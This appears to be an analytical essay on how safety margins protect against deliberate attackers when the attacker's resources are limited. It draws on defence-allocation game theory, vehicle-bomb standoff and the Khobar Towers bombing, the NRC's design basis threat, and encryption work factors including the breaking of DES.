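# When safety margins protect against deliberate attack: limits on the attacker's resources

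## Safety margins and loads chosen by an attacker

A safety margin is the amount by which a system's strength exceeds the load it is expected to carry. Engineers build margins into bridges, ropes, pressure vessels and aircraft, and these make failure rare when the loads come from weather, traffic and wear. But an intelligent attacker can look for a load that breaks the system and apply it on purpose, so it is not obvious that a margin helps against him at all. One answer is that it helps only where physics, cost or lack of access limits the load he can apply. People who protect buildings, design safes or work in cryptography have long faced this question. AI developers now face it too, because they rely on safeguards (measures that stop people from misusing or stealing an AI model) and must judge how hard someone will work to defeat them.

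### Load, capacity and margin

The load is whatever a protection must withstand, such as the weight on a bridge, a blast against a wall, the number of guesses at a password, or the hours a burglar spends drilling into a safe. Capacity is the largest load the protection can withstand. The margin is capacity minus the expected load, and the factor of safety is capacity divided by the expected load. A rope that can hold 10 tonnes and normally carries 2 has a margin of 8 tonnes and a factor of safety of 5.

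Engineers add safety margins because they do not know exactly how large the load will be or how strong the structure is. A passage on safety factors published by Taylor & Francis lists among the reasons higher loads than anyone foresaw, worse material than the designer assumed, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, and unknown failure mechanisms. *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which is calculated to withstand twice the maximal load it will meet in practice. The bridge has a maximal load because lorries come in certain sizes and only so many fit on the span, and this limit does not depend on anyone's intentions.

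A safety factor of 2 can mean very different degrees of safety, depending on how widely loads and strengths vary. The civil-engineering paper *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* therefore treats the factor as a statistical distribution and the probability of failure as the only rational measure of safety. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson instead regard safety factors and probabilistic design as complementary, because in most applications the uncertainties are too great for the calculated probability to count as objective.

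A safety margin is very effective when the distribution of loads is known. Suppose a load varies by chance, following a normal distribution (bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A structure with a capacity of 130 fails under about 1 load in 44. With a capacity of 150, it fails under about 1 in 2,300, and with a capacity of 200, a factor of safety of 2, it fails under roughly 1 in 100 billion.

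### When someone chooses the load

If an attacker chooses the load and the capacity stays at 200, the outcome depends on the largest load he can apply. He never succeeds if that limit is 150. If it is 250, he can always succeed, by applying 201 if he knows the capacity or all 250 if he doesn't. The figure of 1 in 100 billion doesn't apply in either case, because it is the probability of a load above 200 when chance determines the load.

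Extra strength makes failure by chance steadily less likely, but it stops an attacker only once the capacity exceeds the largest load he can apply. Raising the capacity from 200 to 240 reduces the probability of chance failure by a further factor of more than a billion. The attacker who can apply 250 needs more effort at 240 but can still cause a failure. Raising the capacity from 240 to 251 stops him completely.

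Call the largest load he can apply the attacker's limit, written Lmax. For a single way of failing, the margin protects if capacity exceeds Lmax. Few systems have only one. A weight hanging from a wire rope is the simple case in *Factors of safety* (2025), an engineering essay, because the rope has basically one way to fail, while most systems have several. An attacker picks among them, and his limit may differ from one to the next. The full condition is therefore

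C_i > Lmax,i for every path i open to the attacker,

where C_i is the capacity on path i and Lmax,i is the most he can apply there. A vault door with a capacity of 200 and a wall with a capacity of 120 give an attacker limited to 150 an easy choice, and a stronger door would not alter it.

The traditional reasons for a margin still apply under this condition. The defender may overestimate capacity or underestimate Lmax, so she still wants some distance between the two. But she now measures the margin from Lmax, the attacker's limit, instead of from the expected load. Critics can object that some defenders succeed without meeting the condition, and that others meet it on every attack path they thought of and still lose.

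An attacker can face three kinds of limits. A physical limit comes from nature or equipment. The standard example is a vehicle bomb, which can't weigh more than the vehicle can carry. A cost limit exists when a larger load would take more money or effort than the attacker has, or more than success is worth to him. An access limit depends on what he can reach and for how long.

### Dividing a defence budget

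Most defenders have several sites to protect and not enough money for all of them. Bier and Abhichandani (2012), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, use game theory rather than decision theory for this problem when the adversary can adapt, because the defender needs the best defence against the best attack. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the problem explicitly for both chance and strategic threats. They found that the best policy against chance is to concentrate the budget on priority sites, where it has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategist is to spread the budget to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion.

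Their result assumes that each unit of resource spent at a site removes the same amount of damage until the site is fully protected. If a site would suffer damage b without defence and each unit removes a, spending x units there reduces the damage to b − ax, or to zero if ax exceeds b. If the site is struck at random with probability p, each unit prevents pa of damage on average. That amount does not shrink as spending grows, so the defender should fully protect the site with the highest pa before she spends anything on the next. With diminishing returns, she would spread her resources somewhat even against random strikes.

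A defender has 8 units of defence to divide between two sites. Without defence, a strike would cause damage of 100 at site A or 80 at site B, and each unit reduces the damage at its site by 10. A storm will strike exactly one site, A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A strategic attacker will also strike only one, but will choose it after seeing how the defence is divided.

| Units at A and B | Damage left at A and B | Average loss to the storm | Loss to the strategist |
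|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 100 and 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 4.4 and 3.6 (proportional to undefended damage) | 56 and 44 | 49 | 56 |
| 5 and 3 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |

Of these plans, the one that is best against the storm is worst against the strategist, who attacks the unprotected site. Making the possible damage equal at the two sites halves the damage he can do. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2015) extends the analysis to several kinds of resource and many sites. The defender can still reduce the damage at the worst sites to a common level and spend nothing on sites already below it.

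Even so, spreading does not satisfy the condition for protection. The strategist still does damage of 50, and stopping him at both sites would take 18 units. Part of the benefit of spreading also depends on limiting him to one strike, as the example does. If he could hit both sites, he would do total damage of 100 under every row of the table, whether the units were spread or concentrated.

### When the attacker's effort responds to the defence

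The strategist in that example chooses where to strike but not how hard. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let him choose both. In their worked example the probability that an attack does damage is

a / [10(a + d + c)],

where a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's investment, and c is the security that the target has before anyone invests in it. Success is worth u to the attacker and each unit of effort costs him one unit. He adds effort until the next unit would cost more than it gains, which gives a best effort of √(u(d + c)/10) − (d + c), or zero where that expression is negative.

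The attacker's response to a stronger defence depends on the size of the prize, u. If u is no more than 10c, he never attacks. If it is between 10c and 40c, he reduces his effort as the defence grows. Above 40c, he first increases his effort to make up for the better defence, and reduces it only later. With c = 1 and u = 500, he puts about 6.1 units of effort into attacking an undefended target and has an 8.6% chance of doing damage. If the defender invests 11.5 units, the attacker roughly doubles his effort to 12.5, and his chance falls to 5%. This is a smaller reduction than the defender would expect if she assumed his effort would stay at 6.1, which would give a 3.3% chance.

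Past that point further defence discourages him, and at an investment of 49 units he gives up. This is a cost limit, because the attacker could still spend more but it would no longer be worth his while. The threshold is u/10 − c, so it rises with the value of success to the attacker. If success were worth 1,000 to him instead of 500, the defender would need 99 units. She also has to let him see the defence. In the version of the game where each side moves without knowing the other's choice, Zhuang and Bier found that no defensive investment completely deters an attacker who is interested in the target. Even where complete deterrence is possible, it may cost the defender more than it saves her.

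A second target complicates the defender's planning because the attacker can shift his effort to it. In one example, the attacker puts one unit of effort into a lone target, and the defender puts one unit into protecting it against him. Zhuang and Bier then add a target that the attacker values thirty times as highly. He leaves the first alone and puts five units into the second, while the defender stops guarding the first against attack and protects it against natural disaster instead. The attacker shifts because each unit of effort is harder for him to supply the more he has already used across all targets. If every unit were equally hard to supply, the targets would be independent contests, and he would attack every one that was worth the effort. Scarce resources thus make an attacker harder to plan against in one respect, since hardening one site changes the danger at the others.

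Zhuang and Bier offer the model for qualitative insight only. They assume that each side knows the other's values and costs, and that enough defence drives an attack's chance of success towards zero. The result that the attacker eventually gives up depends on the second assumption.

### Why probabilities mislead when the adversary reasons

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for hazards such as reactor accidents. When analysts apply it to terrorism, they commonly multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that the first two numbers depend on what the attacker knows, which may include the assessment itself. If experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, an attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top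 two because the defender has prepared for them and the bottom two because they seem too hard. He would then choose the third, making the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure of his chances, may pick whatever the experts rate most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate as theirs.

Secrecy does not remove the difficulty. In their main example, an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analyst predicts plan B and guards heavily against it. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B will work, and switch to A if it won't. In that case, guarding heavily against B saves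 540,000 lives on average, while guarding lightly against both saves 576,000.

That difference is modest, and if the attacker can learn little beforehand, the conventional answer is right. But the defender may not know which situation she is in. Brown and Cox recommend that she list the possibilities and choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. On their figures, guarding heavily against B leads to an expected 342,000 deaths if the attacker can research both plans and prefers A when both would work. With the divided defence, expected deaths never exceed 144,000.

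Records of past attacks can mislead in the same way. In another invented case, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so the defender strengthens her protection against A. She does not know that elite attackers mostly carried out type A attacks and ordinary attackers mostly type B. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. If the added protection pushes both groups towards B, their success rates roughly double.

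These cases are all hypothetical, and they show that the method can fail but not how often it does. Evidence on how often it fails is scarce. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* describes risk assessment as a central and growing part of American counterterrorism strategy, but finds little developed work on how agencies carry it out. Game theory can also mislead, by overstating how much attackers know and calculate. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) tests how much this matters by modelling an attacker who might or might not respond to the defence, using loss estimates for 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million. Wrongly assuming that the attacker was strategic was generally less damaging than wrongly assuming the opposite, even when the attacker was considerably more likely than not to be non-strategic.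 The model favours the defender, however, by assuming that the government knows where a non-strategic attacker would strike.

Brown and Cox point to a different practice in the US military, whose analysts test infrastructure against the worst attack an adversary could carry out. This requires estimating the most the adversary can do, but not the probability of an attack.

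## Physical limits and assumed limits: vehicle bombs and design basis threats

A defender needs a figure for the attacker's limit to check whether her capacity exceeds it. She can base the figure on a physical constraint, such as the size of the vehicle he has to use, or on the largest attack she intends to prepare for. The second kind of figure is an assumed limit, which protects people only if something enforces it. Vehicle bombs illustrate the difference because physical constraints set part of the limit and guards have to enforce the rest.

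### How a vehicle limits a bomb

A tanker that holds 3,000 gallons of water carries a load of about 25,000 lb, which a family car can't carry however well the attacker plans. The physical limit on a bomb therefore depends on which vehicles can reach the target. A defender can lower the limit for a street by keeping lorries out, but if she leaves it open to all traffic, she has to plan for the largest vehicle that can turn into it.

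Inspection can lower the limit further. The Whole Building Design Guide explains what size of bomb designers of American government buildings should plan for. Outside the secured perimeter, often on a public street, the official criteria call for a charge of hundreds or thousands of pounds of TNT equivalent (the weight of TNT that would produce the same blast). Inside the perimeter, at a loading dock or in an employee's parking space, the planned charge is usually smaller because the criteria assume that guards have inspected the vehicle. Designers base its size on the largest charge the vehicle could carry without attracting attention.

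Designers thus assume a smaller bomb in the same truck once it has passed a checkpoint, although the truck's capacity has not changed. The chance that a guard will notice the charge limits its size, and this limit lasts only as long as the guards keep searching. Under some criteria, designers assume that no weapon gets past the outermost checkpoint. WBDG tells them to verify that assumption before they proceed. If the searches are careless, the walls behind the checkpoint may be too weak for the bombs that can reach them.

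Barriers limit how close the vehicle can come. Designers specify a barrier by the weight and speed of the vehicle it must stop, and the guide gives a range from a 4,000 lb car to a 15,000 lb truck. They typically assume a speed of 30 mph where a street runs parallel to the building, because a driver has to turn towards the barrier, and up to 50 mph at a street corner or a T-junction, where he may have a straight run. The energy of a moving vehicle is proportional to its weight and to the square of its speed, so the truck at 50 mph has about ten times the energy of the car at 30 mph.

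The defender can therefore make the barrier stronger or make the vehicle slower. Reducing a truck's speed from 50 mph to 30 removes almost two-thirds of its energy. If the approach has enough space for several layers of obstacles, such as steps, planters, statues and concrete seats, they can slow the truck and reduce the load on the barrier whatever the driver intends.

An attacker who cannot bring a vehicle close to a building may still carry a bomb up to the wall. WBDG treats a bomb in a briefcase, in a backpack or on a hand truck as a separate threat with its own size limit, which depends on the screening outside the building. The charge is much smaller than a truck could carry, but the attacker can place it directly against the building, so distance no longer protects anyone.

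### How distance offsets the size of the charge

Blast pressure falls very quickly as the blast spreads. Engineers compare explosions of different sizes by their scaled distance,

Z = R / W^(1/3),

where R is the distance from the explosion and W is the weight of the charge in TNT equivalent. Two explosions with the same Z produce about the same peak pressure. The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance. A charge eight times as heavy releases eight times the energy, and at twice the distance that energy has spread through eight times the volume. Doubling the distance therefore offsets eight times the charge, and tripling it offsets 27 times.

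Cube-root scaling helps a defender who has land. If the attacker brings ten times as much explosive, the defender needs only 2.15 times the distance to keep the peak pressure the same. But the area the defender must control grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the radius of a circular perimeter takes four times the land. In a city, other people are already using that land. Halving the distance raises the peak pressure as much as making the charge eight times as heavy.

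The required distance between the perimeter and the building, called the setback or standoff, ranges from tens to hundreds of feet in American criteria. According to WBDG, all the other requirements in those criteria depend on it. Where a site is too small, designers must often strengthen the outside of the building, and in other cases they need a waiver, which lets the project go ahead but doesn't reduce the blast.

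Scaled distance is only a guide to damage. At the same scaled distance, the blast from a larger charge lasts longer, in proportion to the cube root of the charge's weight. If a charge is eight times as heavy and twice as far away, the peak pressure is the same but the blast lasts twice as long, which can do more damage to a heavy structure. Distances chosen only to match the peak pressure are therefore likely to be somewhat too short for larger charges.

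### The bombing of Khobar Towers

Khobar Towers was a housing complex near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In the mid-1990s it housed American, British, French and Saudi forces, including the US Air Force wing that flew patrols over southern Iraq. On 13 November 1995 a car bomb of about 220 lb exploded outside an American military office in Riyadh, killing five Americans and two Indians. American commanders across Saudi Arabia tightened their defences. Over the next seven months, the wing at Khobar Towers introduced more than 130 security measures, according to *Independent Review of the Khobar Towers Bombing* (Record, 1996), the Air Force's inquiry into the later attack on the complex.

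Many of these measures were meant to stop a bomb from getting inside. The guards lengthened the winding approach to the main gate, added a second checkpoint with machine guns, stationed two large trucks beside the road to block it or ram an intruder, and put more concrete barriers along the fence. *Force Protection Assessment of the USCENTCOM AOR and Khobar Towers* (1996), by the Downing Assessment Task Force, which a retired general led for the Secretary of Defense, found that the wing had concentrated on keeping bombs out and neglected other dangers, including a bomb set off outside the fence.

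The barriers did enforce a limit on distance. They were meant to hold a vehicle at the fence, about 80 ft from Building 131, the nearest block of flats on the north side. Beyond the fence was a public car park for a mosque and a recreation area. A security assessment in January 1996 had called the car park a significant weak point, partly because anyone could drive in. Saudi police patrolled it, but no checkpoint controlled what entered. A driver could therefore bring in any vehicle that fitted, with whatever it could carry.

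Record reports that senior officers in Saudi Arabia and Saudi officials generally assumed that no bomb would be larger than the one used in the previous attack, in Riyadh. The wing's commander, Brigadier General Terryl Schwalier, said he expected a "small" bomb. His chief of security police told investigators that he thought even 200 lb was large. The head of an American intelligence team in Riyadh allowed for perhaps 500 lb and never more than 1,000 lb.

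Some available evidence should have made them less sure. The January assessment listed a suicide car bomb that could be "quite large". In April, the local head of the Air Force's investigative service wrote to his headquarters that the strong defences might lead an attacker to strike from outside the perimeter, and he worried about a truck parked close to the fence. That month he briefed Schwalier and his senior staff about a large quantity of explosives destined for coalition military targets. The Downing Assessment Task Force found that the wing did not change its security posture after the briefing.

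None of these warnings specified the size of a bomb, and Record stresses that the intelligence did not suggest one as large as the one used. This helps to explain the officers' judgement. But the Riyadh bomb showed only that attackers could deliver at least 220 lb, and the planners treated that figure as the maximum.

At 9:49 p.m. on 25 June 1996, guards on the roof of Building 131 saw two men back a tanker truck up to the north fence, run to a waiting car and speed away. The guards recognised the danger at once and began knocking on doors, starting on the top floor. They had warned three floors when the truck exploded a few minutes later, killing 19 American servicemen and wounding about 500 people.

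#### How large was the bomb?

The two official inquiries disagreed widely about the size of the bomb. The Downing Assessment Task Force estimated it at the equivalent of 3,000 to 8,000 lb of TNT, and Record gives the task force's most likely figure as about 5,000 lb. Its evidence included an airman who had been in the open 80 ft from the explosion and was on his feet the next day, and the leaves that remained on nearby trees.

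Record preferred an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 lb from the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which had studied the explosion for the Secretary of Defense. The agency compared the crater, about 16 ft deep and 55 ft wide, with craters from test explosions in similar ground, and its best estimate was 23,000 lb. A 5,000 lb charge could have dug such a crater only if it had been more efficient than any known conventional explosive. A separate calculation from broken windows gave 31,000 lb. The airman may have survived because the pressure varied greatly with direction. In the agency's tests, the pressure at 45 degrees from the truck was only a third of that on the building directly behind it.

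The larger estimate has better physical evidence and the support of a panel of outside experts. But the Air Force had an interest in a high estimate, since a larger bomb made its officers' failure to foresee the attack easier to excuse. The dispute matters little for the planning error, because even the lowest estimate is nearly 14 times the size of the Riyadh bomb.

#### What distance would have been enough?

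Cube-root scaling gives the distance the fence would have needed from the building to limit the peak pressure to that of a 220 lb bomb at 80 ft.

| Size of bomb (lb of TNT) | Multiple of the Riyadh bomb | Distance with the same Z as 220 lb at 80 ft |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 80 ft |
| 3,000 | 14 | 191 ft |
| 5,000 | 23 | 227 ft |
| 8,000 | 36 | 265 ft |
| 20,000 | 91 | 360 ft |
| 23,000 | 105 | 377 ft |

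A 20,000 lb bomb at 80 ft produces about the same peak pressure as the Riyadh bomb would at 18 ft. These figures ignore the longer duration of the larger blast and the differences in pressure around the truck, so they are a better guide to the size of the shortfall than to a safe distance.

The defenders underestimated the size of the bomb and overestimated the protection that the fence's distance gave. An explosives expert on the Downing Assessment Task Force calculated that even the bomb they expected, 200 lb at 80 ft, would have killed five to eleven people, mostly through flying glass. The Defense Special Weapons Agency estimated one to five deaths. Yet explosives specialists had advised the base that damage would be slight if vehicles stayed 25 yards from the building, and a security officer at the American embassy said he would have accepted 80 ft even for a 1,000 lb bomb.

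They had also seen a note, written six days after the Riyadh bombing, that discussed a 200 lb car bomb and mentioned a larger perimeter of about 300 ft. The task force read this as a recommendation that the wing had ignored. Record replied that it was only the standard cordon for any suspected bomb and had nothing to do with where to put a fence. In either case, a 300 ft perimeter would have offset a charge of about 11,600 lb, which is more than the task force's highest estimate of the bomb's size and about half of the agency's best estimate.

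Officers at Khobar Towers asked their Saudi counterparts to move the northern fence out by only 10 to 15 ft, mainly to give the guards a better view. An extra 15 ft would have offset an increase in the charge from 220 lb to about 370 lb. The Saudis refused, saying the existing distance was adequate against a bomb like the one in Riyadh. Schwalier did not take the matter higher. A Saudi officer later told the Downing Assessment Task Force that he would have tried to move the fence if anyone had asked him, but the American consul general thought it would have meant "moving heaven and earth". In 1994 the Saudi government had moved the fence closer to the buildings because it blocked the way to people's homes.

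A perimeter of 360 ft was probably not feasible in such a crowded district, but limiting the vehicles would have needed much less land. The local head of the investigative service had suggested closing the car park to traffic, but the Saudis considered this unnecessary given the threat. The wing's commanders could also have moved people out of the rooms that faced the fence, but did not consider it for the same reason. The assumed limit therefore weakened the case for measures that could have enforced a real limit or reduced the harm.

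The task force faulted Schwalier for not adequately protecting his forces, while Record found that he had acted reasonably on the information he had and that no one in the chain of command had committed an offence. But a commander can act reasonably on a mistaken estimate and still leave his people exposed, so Record's finding about his conduct does not settle whether the protection was adequate.

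### The design basis threat

Other defenders write their assumed limit into law. A design basis threat is the official description of the strongest attack that a facility must defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) revised the descriptions for American nuclear power plants and for the fuel facilities that handle the most sensitive nuclear material. Both must protect against sabotage that could release radiation, and the fuel facilities must also protect against theft of the material.

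The attackers in the rule are willing to kill or be killed, know enough about the plant to identify the equipment they need to reach, and may have active help from an employee. They can attack as one group through one entrance, as several groups through several entrances, or as individuals. They may use incapacitating agents, arrive by land or water, and combine an assault with a vehicle bomb. The 2007 revision added bombs carried by boat and attacks on computer systems. It also removed a reference to four-wheel drive, which had restricted the kinds of vehicle operators had to consider.

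The public text of the rule omits the number of attackers, the size of the vehicle bomb and the details of the weapons. The Commission keeps the first two secret and gives operators the weapon details in restricted documents. It can revise these documents without amending the rule, as long as the changes stay within the rule's scope, so it can respond quickly to new intelligence. The secrecy keeps attackers from learning exactly what a plant can withstand, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the assumed limit is high enough. Several commenters objected that the Commission was making rules in secret. The Commission replied that the public text contained every legal requirement.

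#### How the Commission set the threat

The Commission argued that its staff should consider tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, rather than the worst possible attack, because there is "no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived". To decide on the number of attackers, the staff analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. They compared the results with known attacks on protected sites and with terrorist training manuals.

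This is a much broader basis than the single bomb that planners at Khobar Towers used as their guide. The method still relies heavily on what attackers have already done or planned, and the records can be hard to interpret. Some commenters wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that one official report had counted those attacks as four separate hijackings, which makes the largest group only a handful of people, while another had treated them as one act by four teams, which makes it 19.

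The Commission also considered the limits of the defenders. The rule describes the largest adversary that the Commission believes a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Guards at nuclear plants are private employees, and the law restricts their weapons and tactics, so the Commission considered it unreasonable to set a threat that they could defeat only with weapons they are not allowed to have.

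Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, objected that this measures the defender rather than the attacker. The objection is strong because, if the official threat can never exceed what the guards can handle, a plant that meets the rule can handle the attack described in the rule, but this doesn't show that a real attacker is limited to that attack. The Commission wrote that if private forces acquire better means of defence, it may become reasonable to raise the design basis threat. The official threat could then increase because the guards had improved, even if real attackers had not changed.

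Other commenters suspected that the test was a way of saving money. The law forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider cost when it decides what level of protection is adequate. The Commission denied the charge and said that it had relied on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on private forces. It said that operators share responsibility for defending nuclear plants with the police, the armed forces and other government agencies. It also expected guards to resist a stronger attack than the rule describes, although less effectively.

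Critics wanted a clear line between the attacks that operators must defeat and those that the government must defeat. The Commission answered that drawing one was neither possible nor desirable, and that all parties should coordinate their plans. This flexibility may help during an attack, but it leaves unclear beforehand who is responsible for an attack that is too strong for the guards but does not obviously require the army.

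#### Limits set by the material

The Commission could sometimes rely on the material itself to limit theft. In 2005 it allowed the Catawba nuclear plant to test four assemblies of mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, without meeting all the usual requirements against theft. Each assembly was more than 12 ft long and weighed about 1,500 lb, and plutonium made up less than 6% of the fuel by weight. To get enough plutonium for a weapon, a thief would have needed a large quantity of the fuel and an elaborate extraction process. The fuel's size and composition make theft harder even for a thief who knows the regulations.

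The Commission also regards most spent fuel as "self-protecting" because it is large, hot and highly radioactive. This limit on theft depends partly on the thief. The fuel's weight hinders anyone who tries to move it, but radiation works partly by frightening people away, which may not deter the attackers described in the Commission's own rule, who are prepared to die.

#### Why the rule leaves out aircraft

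The most disputed result of the test of what private guards can defeat is that the rule does not require operators to defend against an attack by aircraft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasoned that shooting down an aircraft takes military weapons, such as ground-based missiles, which belong with the Department of Defense. A private company would also need time to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire, and might harm people nearby.

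Instead, the Commission relied on measures that make it harder to seize an aircraft, including reinforced cockpit doors, better screening of passengers and baggage, and more air marshals. These are access limits, which other organisations enforce far from the plant. The Commission can reasonably count them, just as the designer of a loading dock counts the inspection at the gate, but the plant's protection then depends on how well those organisations do their work. At Khobar Towers, American commanders had relied on Saudi patrols in the car park, and the patrols did not stop the truck.

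The Commission did check and supplement this protection. In 2006 it held an exercise with other federal agencies to practise their response to an aircraft attack. It had already ordered operators to prepare ways of keeping the reactor and spent fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. Its engineers studied a limited number of plants and found a low likelihood that an aircraft would both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. This finding concerns the plants' capacity to withstand an attack, and if it held at every plant, it would reduce the need for a limit on the attacker. Studies of other plants were still under way or in preparation when the Commission issued the rule.

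About 820 of the 919 public comments asked the Commission to consider shields of steel beams and cables, placed far enough from the important buildings to break up an aircraft before it hit them. The argument about private guards does not apply to such shields, because they need no missiles and no permission to fire. The Commission rejected the idea because it considered the existing measures to limit the damage sufficient. Its decision therefore depends much more on the engineering studies than on the division of work between guards and soldiers.

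Public Citizen challenged the rule in federal court, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2009. Operators could continue to prepare for the attacks that the Commission thought their guards could fight, while other agencies remained responsible for keeping hijacked aircraft away.

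## Limits set by cost: encryption keys and the work factor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate how strong an attack might be. For some computer protections, a defender can instead calculate how much work it would take to get round them, which security engineers call the work factor, and compare it with the resources of a potential attacker. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder discussed this comparison in 1975, in a tutorial whose design principles still appear in textbooks.

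A four-letter password has 26^4, or 456,976, possible values. Someone who types a guess every ten seconds needs 53 days to try them all, so the password may be good enough against a person at a terminal. A computer that tests a million guesses a second needs less than half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder listed the work factor among the principles that apply only imperfectly to computers. They reasoned that if a computer correctly checks every request, an intruder can't get past it by systematic trying. He has to wait for the hardware to fail or find a mistake in the program, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

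Smith (2012), reviewing their principles, finds that most developers now accept the work factor, partly because they have more experience with other kinds of flaw. But he adds that the figures for different attacks often can't be compared. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both work by trial and error, but they take very different kinds of effort. A defender may know exactly how much work one attack takes and have only a guess for another. The work factor she can calculate is the most effort an attacker would need, since he is free to use an easier attack.

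### Why key length is such a strong margin

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and an attacker with no better method has to try them one by one. On average he finds the right key after trying half of them. Each extra bit doubles his work and adds almost nothing to the defender's. A 256-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 times as many possible values as a 128-bit key. In the Advanced Encryption Standard, the US government's standard cipher, the longer key takes about 40% more computation because the cipher scrambles the data 14 times instead of 10.

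Physics gives a rough idea of how large these numbers are. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Suppose an attacker's computer performs only one such irreversible operation per key, which is enough to count through the keys but not to test them. Counting to 2^128 then takes about 10^18 joules, or 270 terawatt-hours. This is a little under 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year, so a large country could conceivably supply it. Counting to 2^256 takes about 3 × 10^56 joules, nearly 3 trillion times what the Sun will emit in its whole lifetime of about 10 billion years.

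Real searches use far more energy than this minimum. If testing a key took 10,000 bit operations and each operation used a thousand times the minimum energy, searching through 2^128 keys would use about 10^25 joules, more than the world now consumes in 10,000 years. For a 56-bit key, the minimum is only 0.0002 joules, but the first publicly known machine that could find such a key quickly cost almost a quarter of a million dollars.

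The minimum energy also depends on assumptions that an attacker might avoid. It is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvin would need a hundredth of the energy needed at 300 kelvin. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the minimum, and a quantum computer could search in fewer steps. The calculation also applies only if the attacker has to try the keys one by one. If a flaw in the cipher lets him skip most of them, or if he can steal the key, the defender can infer little from the key's length about how much work the attack will take.

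### How fast the attacker's cost rises

An attack-cost curve describes how the resources an attacker needs to succeed increase as the defender adds protection. The curve is exponential for a secret key and cubic for distance from a bomb, where doubling the distance offsets eight times the charge.

In other cases, the attacker's work grows much more slowly as the secret gets longer. An eight-letter password has about 209 billion possible values, but if the computer confirms the first four letters before it checks the last four, an attacker can solve each half separately and needs at most 913,952 guesses. Another block of four letters, checked in the same way, adds at most 456,976 more. A longer key does not add to the attacker's work at all if he can read messages on the sender's own computer before she encrypts them.

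| Protection | Effect of doubling it on the attacker's cost | What offsets a thousandfold increase in his resources |
|---|---|---|
| 128-bit secret key | 3 × 10^38 times as high | 10 more bits |
| Distance from a bomb | 8 times as high | 10 times the distance, or 100 times the land |
| Password in blocks that the computer checks separately | Twice as high | 1,000 times as many blocks |
| Longer key when the attacker can read the message before encryption | Unchanged | Nothing |

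Suppose two defenders each have a capacity 1,000 times the attacker's limit, one through distance and the other through key length, and the attacker's resources double every two years. If neither defender responds, both margins will be gone in about 20 years. The defender with the key can maintain hers by adding one bit every two years, or she can add 50 bits now and be safe from this growth for another century. The defender who relies on distance has to control 59% more land every two years, which she can't keep doing.

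Because each bit added to a key doubles the work of trying every possible key, a defender can also easily allow for mistakes about the attacker. By the highest of the best estimates, the bomb at Khobar Towers was 105 times as large as the one its defenders had in mind. A defender who underestimated a codebreaker's computing power by the same factor could make up for it with seven more bits. If she adds several times that number as a precaution, she hardly needs an accurate estimate of his resources.

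### How faster hardware broke DES

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 for unclassified data. IBM had designed it and the National Security Agency (NSA) had modified it. Its 56-bit keys had about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values. Cryptographers argued for twenty years that this was too few, while officials maintained that decrypting a single message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months.

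In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, settled the argument by building its own machine. According to EFF, the machine took less than a year to build, cost less than $250,000, and found the key to a test message in 56 hours by trying more than 88 billion keys a second. EFF was somewhat lucky, because the machine had searched only about a quarter of the possible keys. At that speed, searching all the keys would have taken nine and a half days, and the average search would have taken a little under five.

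Volunteers had already broken DES by linking tens of thousands of computers over the internet, most recently in 39 days. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, explained that the new machine mattered more because a spy could use a private machine to read real secrets, but not a vast public collaboration, which nobody can hide. Six months later the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs together found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, as EFF (1999) reported.

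A second machine would have been much cheaper. Rambus, a chip company that later bought the principal designer's firm, says most of the budget went on research and design. EFF also published the complete design in a book. By 2012 two security researchers were offering the public a cloud service that could recover a DES key in about a day, according to WordDisk's *Deep Crack*.

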